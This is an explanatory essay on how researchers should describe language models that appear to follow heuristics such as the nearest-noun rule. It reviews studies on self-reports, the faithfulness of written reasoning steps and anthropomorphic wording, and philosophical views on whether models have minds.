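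Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated Betley's experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* and found evidence for a simple mechanism of this kind. After ordinary fine-tuning, 100% of the answers about risk correctly described the trained tendency, as did 82% of the answers from a model trained to write insecure code. The researchers then added a fixed list of numbers, fitted to the training examples for each task, to the original model's activations without fine-tuning it. This produced correct descriptions 100% of the time for risk and 87% for insecure code. A list fitted to one task produced correct descriptions on the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

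A constant shift toward risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would be accurate even if the model had not examined its choices. It would still be evidence about the model, because the same shift would have caused both the choices and the answer. Plunkett's results are harder to explain this way, because no single shift could produce 500 different weights. Instead, each character's name might bring up its own associations with ceiling height or floor area, which would affect both choices and reports.

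Reports about tendencies that nobody deliberately trained are much less informative. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, including one that measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. However, asking them to predict the behavior of "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The small accuracy of the self-reports seems to have come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

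Training can improve models' predictions of their own behavior. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to make these predictions did better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar also improved predictions through training, but the improvements didn't carry over to other kinds of question, and the training changed the behavior the models were supposed to predict.

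A heuristic for control sentences would be narrow, like the preferences in Plunkett's study, but no one would have put it in the model on purpose. A model's report that it picks the first noun would therefore be a reasonable hypothesis to test, but weak evidence on its own.

### When the rule comes before the answer

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, and the answer can depend on that text. If such a model writes that the person who makes a promise performs the action and then answers "Avery", its input at that point includes a statement of the rule, so it could be explicitly following the rule. As with a rule stored in a conventional program, we can test this by changing the statement and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

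In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a large test of this kind on three small open models. They took correct answers with several written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The alteration might change a 2 to a 7 or rule out the correct multiple-choice option. The table shows how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

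| Model | School math problems | General knowledge | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the tasks they found harder. The DeepSeek model, which had special training in reasoning, followed them less often overall. The types of alteration also differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu ran matched comparisons on Gemma. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the school problems but in 64.5% on difficult multi-step arithmetic.

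The figures for the hard reasoning tasks are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that it had followed the error in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three tasks stayed the same.

A model that ignores an altered step may still have relied on the original one. The question remains in the prompt, so the model could have recomputed the result because the altered step was wrong. Jia and Mu also stress that they measured only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the answer.

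Tests like this can also make copying look like reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to read, many of which ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered one small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points if the answer line had been removed first. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always gave a wrong answer, but a model with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. Jia and Mu's method avoids part of this problem by deleting the later steps, but some of their alterations state a wrong answer outright, which a model could copy.

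### Whether the steps are a record of thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that readers shouldn't treat the steps a model writes before its answer as an account of how it reached that answer. They accept that writing the steps improves answers, but note that training typically rewards a correct final answer regardless of what the steps contain. Steps that look like human scratch work may only imitate the style of the training text.

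Their main evidence comes from small transformers that learned to solve mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, so the researchers could use a program to check whether a model's steps were valid. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct paths. The researchers then trained models on examples that paired each maze with the steps for a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as models trained on the right steps, and accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed right and wrong steps. The benefit of training on steps apparently didn't depend on whether they matched the maze.

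This shows that steps can help a model without meaning what they appear to mean. It is weaker evidence about large models that write in English, because they have learned from a vast amount of text where the steps do bear on the conclusion. The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and training on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than training on correct steps. That result is more relevant to ordinary models, though a model trained on wrong steps may work differently from one that wasn't.

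*State over Tokens* (2025) agrees that the steps are not a faithful explanation of the computation, but argues that we also need to say what they are. It describes them as an important part of the process and adds that a reader can sometimes follow them logically to the answer. On this view, the tokens carry the state of the computation from one step to the next. Notes can do this even if someone else would misunderstand how the writer uses them.

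*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) offers a different reply, based on the length of models' written steps. Sums that require carrying are harder for people, and models write more steps for them. The format of the problem affects how much harder these sums are for people, and it affects the length of models' steps in a similar way, with a closer match in larger models. The paper argues that anyone who regards the steps as mere performance has to explain this match, though it doesn't claim to settle whether they are faithful. Kambhampati and colleagues' results offer a partial answer. Their maze models often wrote extremely long solutions for grids with no walls, so length may track difficulty only on problems like those in training. Text that imitates written carrying would also be longer whenever there is something to carry, whatever the network computes internally.

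Some researchers avoid the dispute by treating the steps a model writes as more output to explain. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) analyzes 1,741 such texts as "further behavior" rather than as evidence about the mechanism. That is a sensible default, but altering the text can show more about the mechanism in a particular case.

For control sentences, a researcher could test whether a reasoning model follows the rule it writes down by altering that rule. The researcher could give the model an invented verb, tell it that the verb means "to give someone your word", and let it write down who performs the action. The researcher would then change "the person giving their word" to "the person receiving it", delete everything after that, and let the model continue. The altered rule contains no names, so the model couldn't copy the answer from it. If the answers switched to the other person across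 many verbs and names, the model would be explicitly following the written rule in those cases. If they didn't switch, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could have used the definition in the prompt to correct the rule.

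## Whether to write that a model uses a heuristic

A researcher who finds that a model's answers match the nearest-noun rule still has to decide how to describe the match. "The model uses a heuristic" is short and sounds natural. In 2022, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme were more careful and said they were not suggesting that their models were "following" one. Researchers disagree about how careful to be, and some think such caution can go too far.

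### What readers take from the wording

Human-like descriptions of software are common in research papers and have become more so. Ibrahim and Cheng measured this with AnthroScore, which uses an older language model, RoBERTa, to fill a gap in a sentence. Given "The model struggles with promises", for example, the method hides "The model" and compares the probabilities of human pronouns, such as "she", with those of non-human ones, such as "it":

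A = log (P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

If A is above zero, a human pronoun fits better. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. Among more than 200,000 computer-science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model, the share they counted as anthropomorphic rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate collection of more than 50,000 abstracts on computational linguistics, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022, and was highest for work on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems.

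The figures measure how often researchers write this way, but not how often the description is unjustified, because the score depends only on which pronoun sounds natural. Longer abstracts are also more likely to be counted, since one sentence is enough.

Ibrahim and Cheng are concerned mainly with five assumptions they see behind the wording: that human-like methods are the best way for models to do tasks, that models must reason explicitly about human values to be safe and helpful, that tests of models should resemble tests of people, that human-like behavior deserves the judgments we make about human intentions, and that talking to a model works like talking to a person. They argue that such assumptions can narrow the search for solutions. For example, someone who thinks of a model as a flatterer may try to fix it with prompts about standing up for itself and overlook remedies that have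 no human counterpart. They rely on case studies, which don't show that the wording caused anyone to choose a worse method. They also grant that human analogies have led to advances, and don't ask researchers to drop the terms.

There is experimental evidence that descriptions of language models affect the general public. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, recruited 489 US adults without expertise in AI and analyzed the answers of 470. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator and similar scripts, but one presented language models as machines that predict words, one as tools with many uses, and one as companions. Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable). In the table,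 "body" covers items such as hunger and fear, "heart" covers items such as pride and telling right from wrong, and "mind" covers items such as remembering and paying attention.

| Video | All items | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
| Machine | 2.80 | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 |
| Tool | 2.90 | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 |
| Companion | 3.37 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 |

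Only the companion video reliably changed the ratings, raising the average by about half a point. Ratings rose even for capacities the video never mentioned (from 2.66 to 3.05), so people apparently weren't just repeating its claims. The machine video did not reliably lower the ratings, so reminding readers that a model predicts words may do little to correct an impression they already have.

The experiment is weaker evidence about research papers. The companion video told viewers that talking to a language model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", whereas papers about heuristics are worded more like the two videos that made no reliable difference. Chen and colleagues also measured only survey answers, not how people later used the systems. A more direct test would describe the same result to two groups of readers, telling one that a model "follows" the nearest-noun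 rule and the other that its outputs fit the rule. Both groups would then say what they expected the model to do with an unfamiliar verb and whether they thought it could state the rule.

### The case for restraint

The best argument for careful wording is that readers are unusually prone to see a mind behind text. Freire and colleagues, in their September 2026 overview, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could give fluent and relevant answers on almost any subject, so such answers were decent evidence of human thought. Descartes even considered them the only reliable outward sign of it. Language models now produce the same kind of text by other means, so it is weaker evidence of a mind than it used to be, even though it gives just as strong an impression of one.

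Mistakes can create this impression too. If a model is given "Avery promised Casey to come" and answers "Casey" when asked who will come, a reader who knows about Carol Chomsky's experiments may think the model misunderstood the sentence as a child would. But a preference for the last option in the prompt would produce the same answer.

Grammar may add to the problem. Freire and colleagues point out that a verb like "says" makes its subject an agent, so readers of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" are encouraged to think of a speaker. They recommend making the researchers the subject instead, as in "We observe that the outputs reach a score similar to people's". The effect of the verb alone seems minor, since nobody thinks a river that "follows" a valley has a plan. Such verbs are more likely to mislead readers about language models because so much else about the models already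 suggests a person.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has a different reason for restraint. Suppose someone types "The capital city of the Netherlands is" and the model continues with "Amsterdam". According to *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023), Shanahan thinks the person has really asked which word is likely to come next, given the statistics of the training text, so the model's answer doesn't show that it knows any geography. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that this overlooks how the model arrives at the word. Training on prediction can lead a network to represent grammatical structure and relations between concepts, even though nobody explicitly trained it to.

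A system can predict the next word in different ways, such as consulting a list, copying the nearest noun or working out who made a promise. Researchers therefore can't tell that a model uses a heuristic just because its answers match one.

Human-like terms are hard to avoid because their replacements are often metaphors too. Freire and colleagues list "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit" as proposed substitutes for "hallucination", and each brings in its own assumptions. They accept mental vocabulary as shorthand when the writer makes clear how much it covers and separates a comparison of behavior from a claim about what produces it.

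### What successful prediction justifies

Others think an attribution needs no further support if it predicts well. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one would trace the electricity through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one would follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks, but by 1971 the best programs were already too complex for this, even for their designers. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it.

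Dennett isn't bothered by doubts about whether the computer "really" has beliefs. The predictions are the same whether its information is called "beliefs" or something more neutral. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and the same person can treat the machine as an opponent during a game and as a broken appliance when it needs repair.

The intentional stance gives little support for saying that a model uses whatever heuristic predicts its answers, because the stance predicts the *rational* answer. For "Avery promised Casey to come", it predicts "Avery", since a competent reader who wanted to be right would say that. When such a prediction fails, Dennett says, we first change our assumptions about what the system knows. Here, we might suppose that the model takes "promised" to mean "told". We question its rationality only if that doesn't work, and as the exceptions accumulate, we end up predicting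 from the design stance instead.

"The model picks the nearest noun" is a claim of that last kind, because it describes how the system works, including where it works badly. The two explanations also lead to different predictions for "Casey was told by Avery to come". A model that had only mistaken the meaning of "promised" should answer "Casey", while one that picked the nearest noun should answer "Avery".

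Dennett also denies that successful intentional predictions can confirm any particular picture of a system's design. His example is a mouse that sees a cat on its left and cheese on its right. We can say that the mouse believes "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left", or that it has a rule leading directly from seeing the cat to turning right. Both descriptions predict that the mouse will turn right. Similarly, we can't tell from prediction alone whether a language model represents a rule or only executes it.

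Dennett allows psychologists to describe parts of a system as sending "messages" or "commands" before they know the mechanism. He calls this taking out a loan of intelligence, because the theory now needs something that can understand the messages. The theorist then has to find a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything. A researcher who writes that a model "recruits" information about who promised what has taken out such a loan, and intervening on the model's activations is one way to start looking for the mechanism.

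Van Dijk and colleagues extend the pragmatic view to language models. They argue that we can't observe other people's mental states either, but that attributing them is useful. If someone runs toward a bus stop, assuming they want to catch the bus explains the running and predicts that they may wave to the driver. Similarly, saying that "the system confuses X with Y" can help a user understand an error and rephrase a request. Van Dijk and colleagues think this practical value justifies the attribution, and that asking whether the understanding is "real" adds nothing.

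Van Dijk and colleagues accept that researchers may refuse to attribute mental states to models, an exception that matters for research papers. Scientists, unlike everyday users, also want a description to cohere with accepted theories, explain things simply and apply widely. Van Dijk and colleagues add that they aren't recommending that anyone make such attributions.

Some claims about heuristics do badly even by the everyday standard. For example, most predictions from the second-noun rule for GPT-3 were wrong once the prompts contained extra questions.

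### How caution can become a bias

"The model uses a heuristic" can also belittle a model. It often means that the model *merely* uses a heuristic and lacks the ability that the test was supposed to measure. That judgment can reflect anthropocentric bias. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish two forms of this bias in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*.

One mistake is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability. Psychologists know this mistake from work with animals. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal that doesn't care about red marks will fail even if it recognizes itself.

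Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle for language models. The question format can make a task harder, as Hu and Frank found. One mechanism in a network can interfere with another, as in the modular-addition networks. A network can also have too little room for computation. Jacob Pfau and colleagues tested transformers on whether a set of numbers contains three that add up to zero. The networks did no better than the baseline when they had to answer immediately, but their accuracy was perfect when they could first produce a row of dots. Although the dots carried no information about the numbers, they gave the networks more steps in which to compute.

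Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the people get more preparation than the models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than models at matching verbs to subjects in nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. The 2022 control study also gave its models no examples, whereas Carol Chomsky made sure each child knew what a promise was before the test. The models' errors are therefore not directly comparable with the children's.

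Someone defending a model could blame any failure on some other difficulty in the task, so that explanation needs its own evidence. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly. Mitchell answered that people solve it without counting. Millière and Rathkopf think that people also have to keep track of their place in the alphabet but find it easy, so the obstacle is much greater for models. One test is to give the model a program that counts for it. If it then solves the puzzles, counting was probably the problem, but if it still fails, the original criticism becomes more plausible.

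The other form of anthropocentric bias is to discount a model's success because its method isn't the human one. Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that differs from the one people use. Someone who concludes that it can't really add has made the human method part of the definition of adding. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method should be judged by whether it works for new problems. By this standard, an odd method that generalizes counts as competence, while a huge table of memorized sums does not.

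Saying that Llama3-8B only uses a "bag of heuristics" to add may mean that its method fails on certain kinds of sum, which researchers can test. If it means that the model doesn't carry the one as children learn to, the complaint is only that the model adds differently from people.

One might object that people are the only sensible standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they want to use these as a template for the search, not as conditions that every system must meet.

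The two forms of bias affect claims about heuristics differently. A model can use a heuristic without having a humanlike mechanism, but to use the heuristic that children use, it must at least work through similar steps. Critics of that stronger claim aren't biased if they ask for evidence of those steps.

### Arguments over whether models have minds

Some philosophers think common reasons for denying minds to models are weaker than they seem. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two. The *robustness strategy* points to failures on slightly changed tasks. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect memorized answers. The *etiological strategy* points to where the behavior came from. If training on human text already explains why a model writes about its feelings, we don't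 need the feelings to explain it.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue against the robustness strategy that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the difficulty is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they don't understand the story. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that both strategies can weaken the case that models have minds, but deny that either settles the matter. They think people's everyday attributions of undemanding states, such as beliefs, are a reasonable starting point that later evidence can overturn, but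 they call for more caution about consciousness.

As the Moses example suggests, nearest-noun errors in control sentences with "promised" don't prove that a model can't interpret such sentences correctly, because the model may use a shortcut only in some conditions.

Arguments about where a model's explanation came from are strongest when there is also evidence that the model uses a different mechanism, as there was for Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one. If researchers had not traced the model's features, the explanation's origin in schoolbook accounts would have been only a reason to doubt it.

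Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticize people who dismiss a model as "just a next-token predictor" or "just a machine". They respond to the first phrase by describing humans as "just next-child producers", since evolution selected for reproduction. The comparison shows that a simple goal can shape a complicated system. The second phrase, in its strongest form, makes cognition human by definition, and they note that biologists learned a great deal by refusing to exclude animals in this way. They say they aren't making a positive case that models think. They recommend modesty about human cognition, the same standards for people and models, and a focus on observable performance.

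Applying the same standards to children and models is easy to support, but it also means that researchers who wouldn't accept matching answers as proof that a child follows a rule shouldn't accept them as proof that a model does. Emphasizing performance is less helpful when the claim is about heuristics, because different mechanisms can produce the same performance, as they did in DA and ESIM on the original HANS test.

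In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sorts the possible positions by whether current models have mental states and whether it is appropriate to speak as if they did. Shevlin uses "mental states" in a fairly thin sense that does not assume consciousness.

- *Mindless machines*: models have no mental states, and talking as if they did is a mistake.
- *Mere roleplayers*: models have no mental states, but such talk is useful, as it is for characters in a novel.
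- *Minimal cognitive agents*: models may have limited states that resemble beliefs and desires, to some degree.

Shevlin argues against viewing models as mindless machines because a full description of their computation doesn't make other descriptions redundant. A scientist can explain how people sense temperature by what the sense is for, by how signals from warm and cold sensors combine, or by the nerves involved, and all three explanations can be true. Similarly, "it multiplies matrices", "it predicts the next word" and "it picks the nearest noun" could all be true of one model.

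The comparison with role-play comes from Shanahan and colleagues. It works well when a chatbot claims to be wearing a blazer, as one did while running a vending business for Anthropic. It could also explain some errors. If a prompt asks for a five-year-old's answers, a five-year-old's mistakes in the output are weak evidence of how the model handles "promised" in general. Shevlin objects that role-play normally needs an actor, whose real intentions explain what the character does. If there is no actor, something else has to explain why current models keep stable goals while taking in new information and using tools.

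Shevlin finds the idea of minimal agents more promising, but doesn't claim to have established it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that real beliefs need internal representations with a particular structure, which models may well lack. Models more easily qualify as having beliefs on Dennett's view, but one worry is that chess computers would then have beliefs too. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model's cover nearly everything people write about and can combine to guide action. Treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions would allow for both what the two systems share and how they differ.

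### Thermostats and chess programs

Most of this dispute doesn't matter to a claim about heuristics. An engineer can say that a thermostat uses a simple rule, such as "heat when the room is below 19 degrees", without suggesting that it has beliefs about the room. A programmer can say that a chess program uses a heuristic for judging positions, such as adding up the values of the pieces. Neither "uses" nor "heuristic" has to refer to anything mental. Someone who thinks that language models are mindless machines can still accept that one contains a component that copies the nearest name into the output.

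An engineer can point to the switch in a thermostat, and a programmer can point to a line of code, because someone put it there. "The thermostat uses a rule" is therefore a modest claim about a known mechanism. Researchers who test language models usually can't point to such a mechanism. Nobody wrote the nearest-noun rule into the model, and a researcher who has seen only the answers doesn't know whether it is there. "The language model uses the nearest-noun rule" may therefore claim more than the evidence supports, even if it attributes nothing human to the model.

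In some contexts, saying that a model uses a heuristic is a claim about its mental processes. Shevlin distinguishes shallow concepts, which depend mainly on what a system does, from deep ones, which depend on how it does it. The concept of mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people report having no mental images but still do well on tasks that involve rotating objects, and we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind. Verbs differ in the same way. In Shevlin's example, "fly" applies to airplanes and rockets as well as birds, but "swim" applies only to certain ways of moving through water.

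Authors define "heuristic" differently. Sasaki and colleagues' definition concerns only the answers a cue would give, while Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's refers to cognitive processes. If a paper takes a heuristic from research on children and says that a model "uses" it, many readers will assume the second meaning. The author can prevent this by stating which meaning applies.

The phrase "uses a heuristic" leaves unclear whether the researcher has found a pattern in the model's answers or a mechanism inside the model. This is a better reason to be careful with the phrase than the fear that it makes readers think the model has a mind, which the evidence about readers only weakly supports.

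### One finding in three versions

De-Dios-Flores and colleagues concluded that their Spanish models "resort to a heuristic based on linear proximity", because the adjective in sentences like "María promised Manuel to be tidier" often agreed with Manuel instead of María. A reader could take that conclusion to mean any of the following:

- **The outputs fit the rule.** "In active sentences with verbs like 'promise', the models usually gave a higher probability to the adjective that agrees with the nearest name."
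- **An internal structure implements the rule.** "The models contain a mechanism that carries the gender of the nearest name to the adjective, and this mechanism causes the errors."
- **The model follows the rule.** "The models consult a statement of the nearest-name rule when they choose the adjective."

The first version needs only evidence from outputs. Accuracy has to be well below 50%, because guessing would explain a score near that level. Some sentences also have to put the man's name first, as in "Manuel promised María to be tidier", and others the woman's, to rule out a general preference for masculine adjectives. The published result supports this version, although the patient rule fits active sentences like these equally well. A passive such as "Manuel was persuaded by María to be tidier" could distinguish the two rules, since the nearest-name rule predicts a feminine adjective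 and the patient rule a masculine one.

The second version requires looking inside a particular model. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) set out a series of tests, using the choice between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A probe should be able to read from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. Removing only that information should make the model worse at choosing the verb. When the model gets a sentence wrong, the probe should show the wrong value, and correcting that value in the activations should correct the verb.

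For the Spanish sentences, the same tests would start with a probe for the gender of the nearest name. If the model uses the nearest name, changing that gender in the activations should switch the adjective, and changing the other name's gender should make no difference. But a model that wrongly identified Manuel as the person who is to be tidier might also pass, because Manuel's gender would determine its adjective too. To show that nearness is responsible, the researcher would have to change what the model represents about the names' positions and find that the adjective then agrees with the name represented as nearest.

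The mechanism may also be messier than the sentence describing it suggests. Researchers found that a small network trained on the board game Othello had an internal map of the board. When they flipped a square on that map, the network's next move changed to suit the altered position. Millière and Buckner report that later work found a large collection of local rules, some of which conflicted, rather than the single tidy model of the game that this result suggested. If the Spanish models work similarly, a weaker sentence would be needed, such as "several mechanisms favor the nearest name, and together they usually outweigh the verb".

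The third version has no support. It requires evidence that the model consults a statement of the rule, and that changing "nearest" to "first" in that statement changes the adjectives to match. The reported results include no such statement, either in a prompt or inside the models, which fill in a single word without writing any steps. A reasoning model that wrote out the rule before answering would at least provide a statement to change.

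"Uses" is a reasonable verb for the second version if the author says it refers to a mechanism. For results based only on outputs, "fits" is more accurate. It also takes no extra space in an abstract, since "The outputs fit the nearest-noun rule" has as many words as "The models use the nearest-noun rule".
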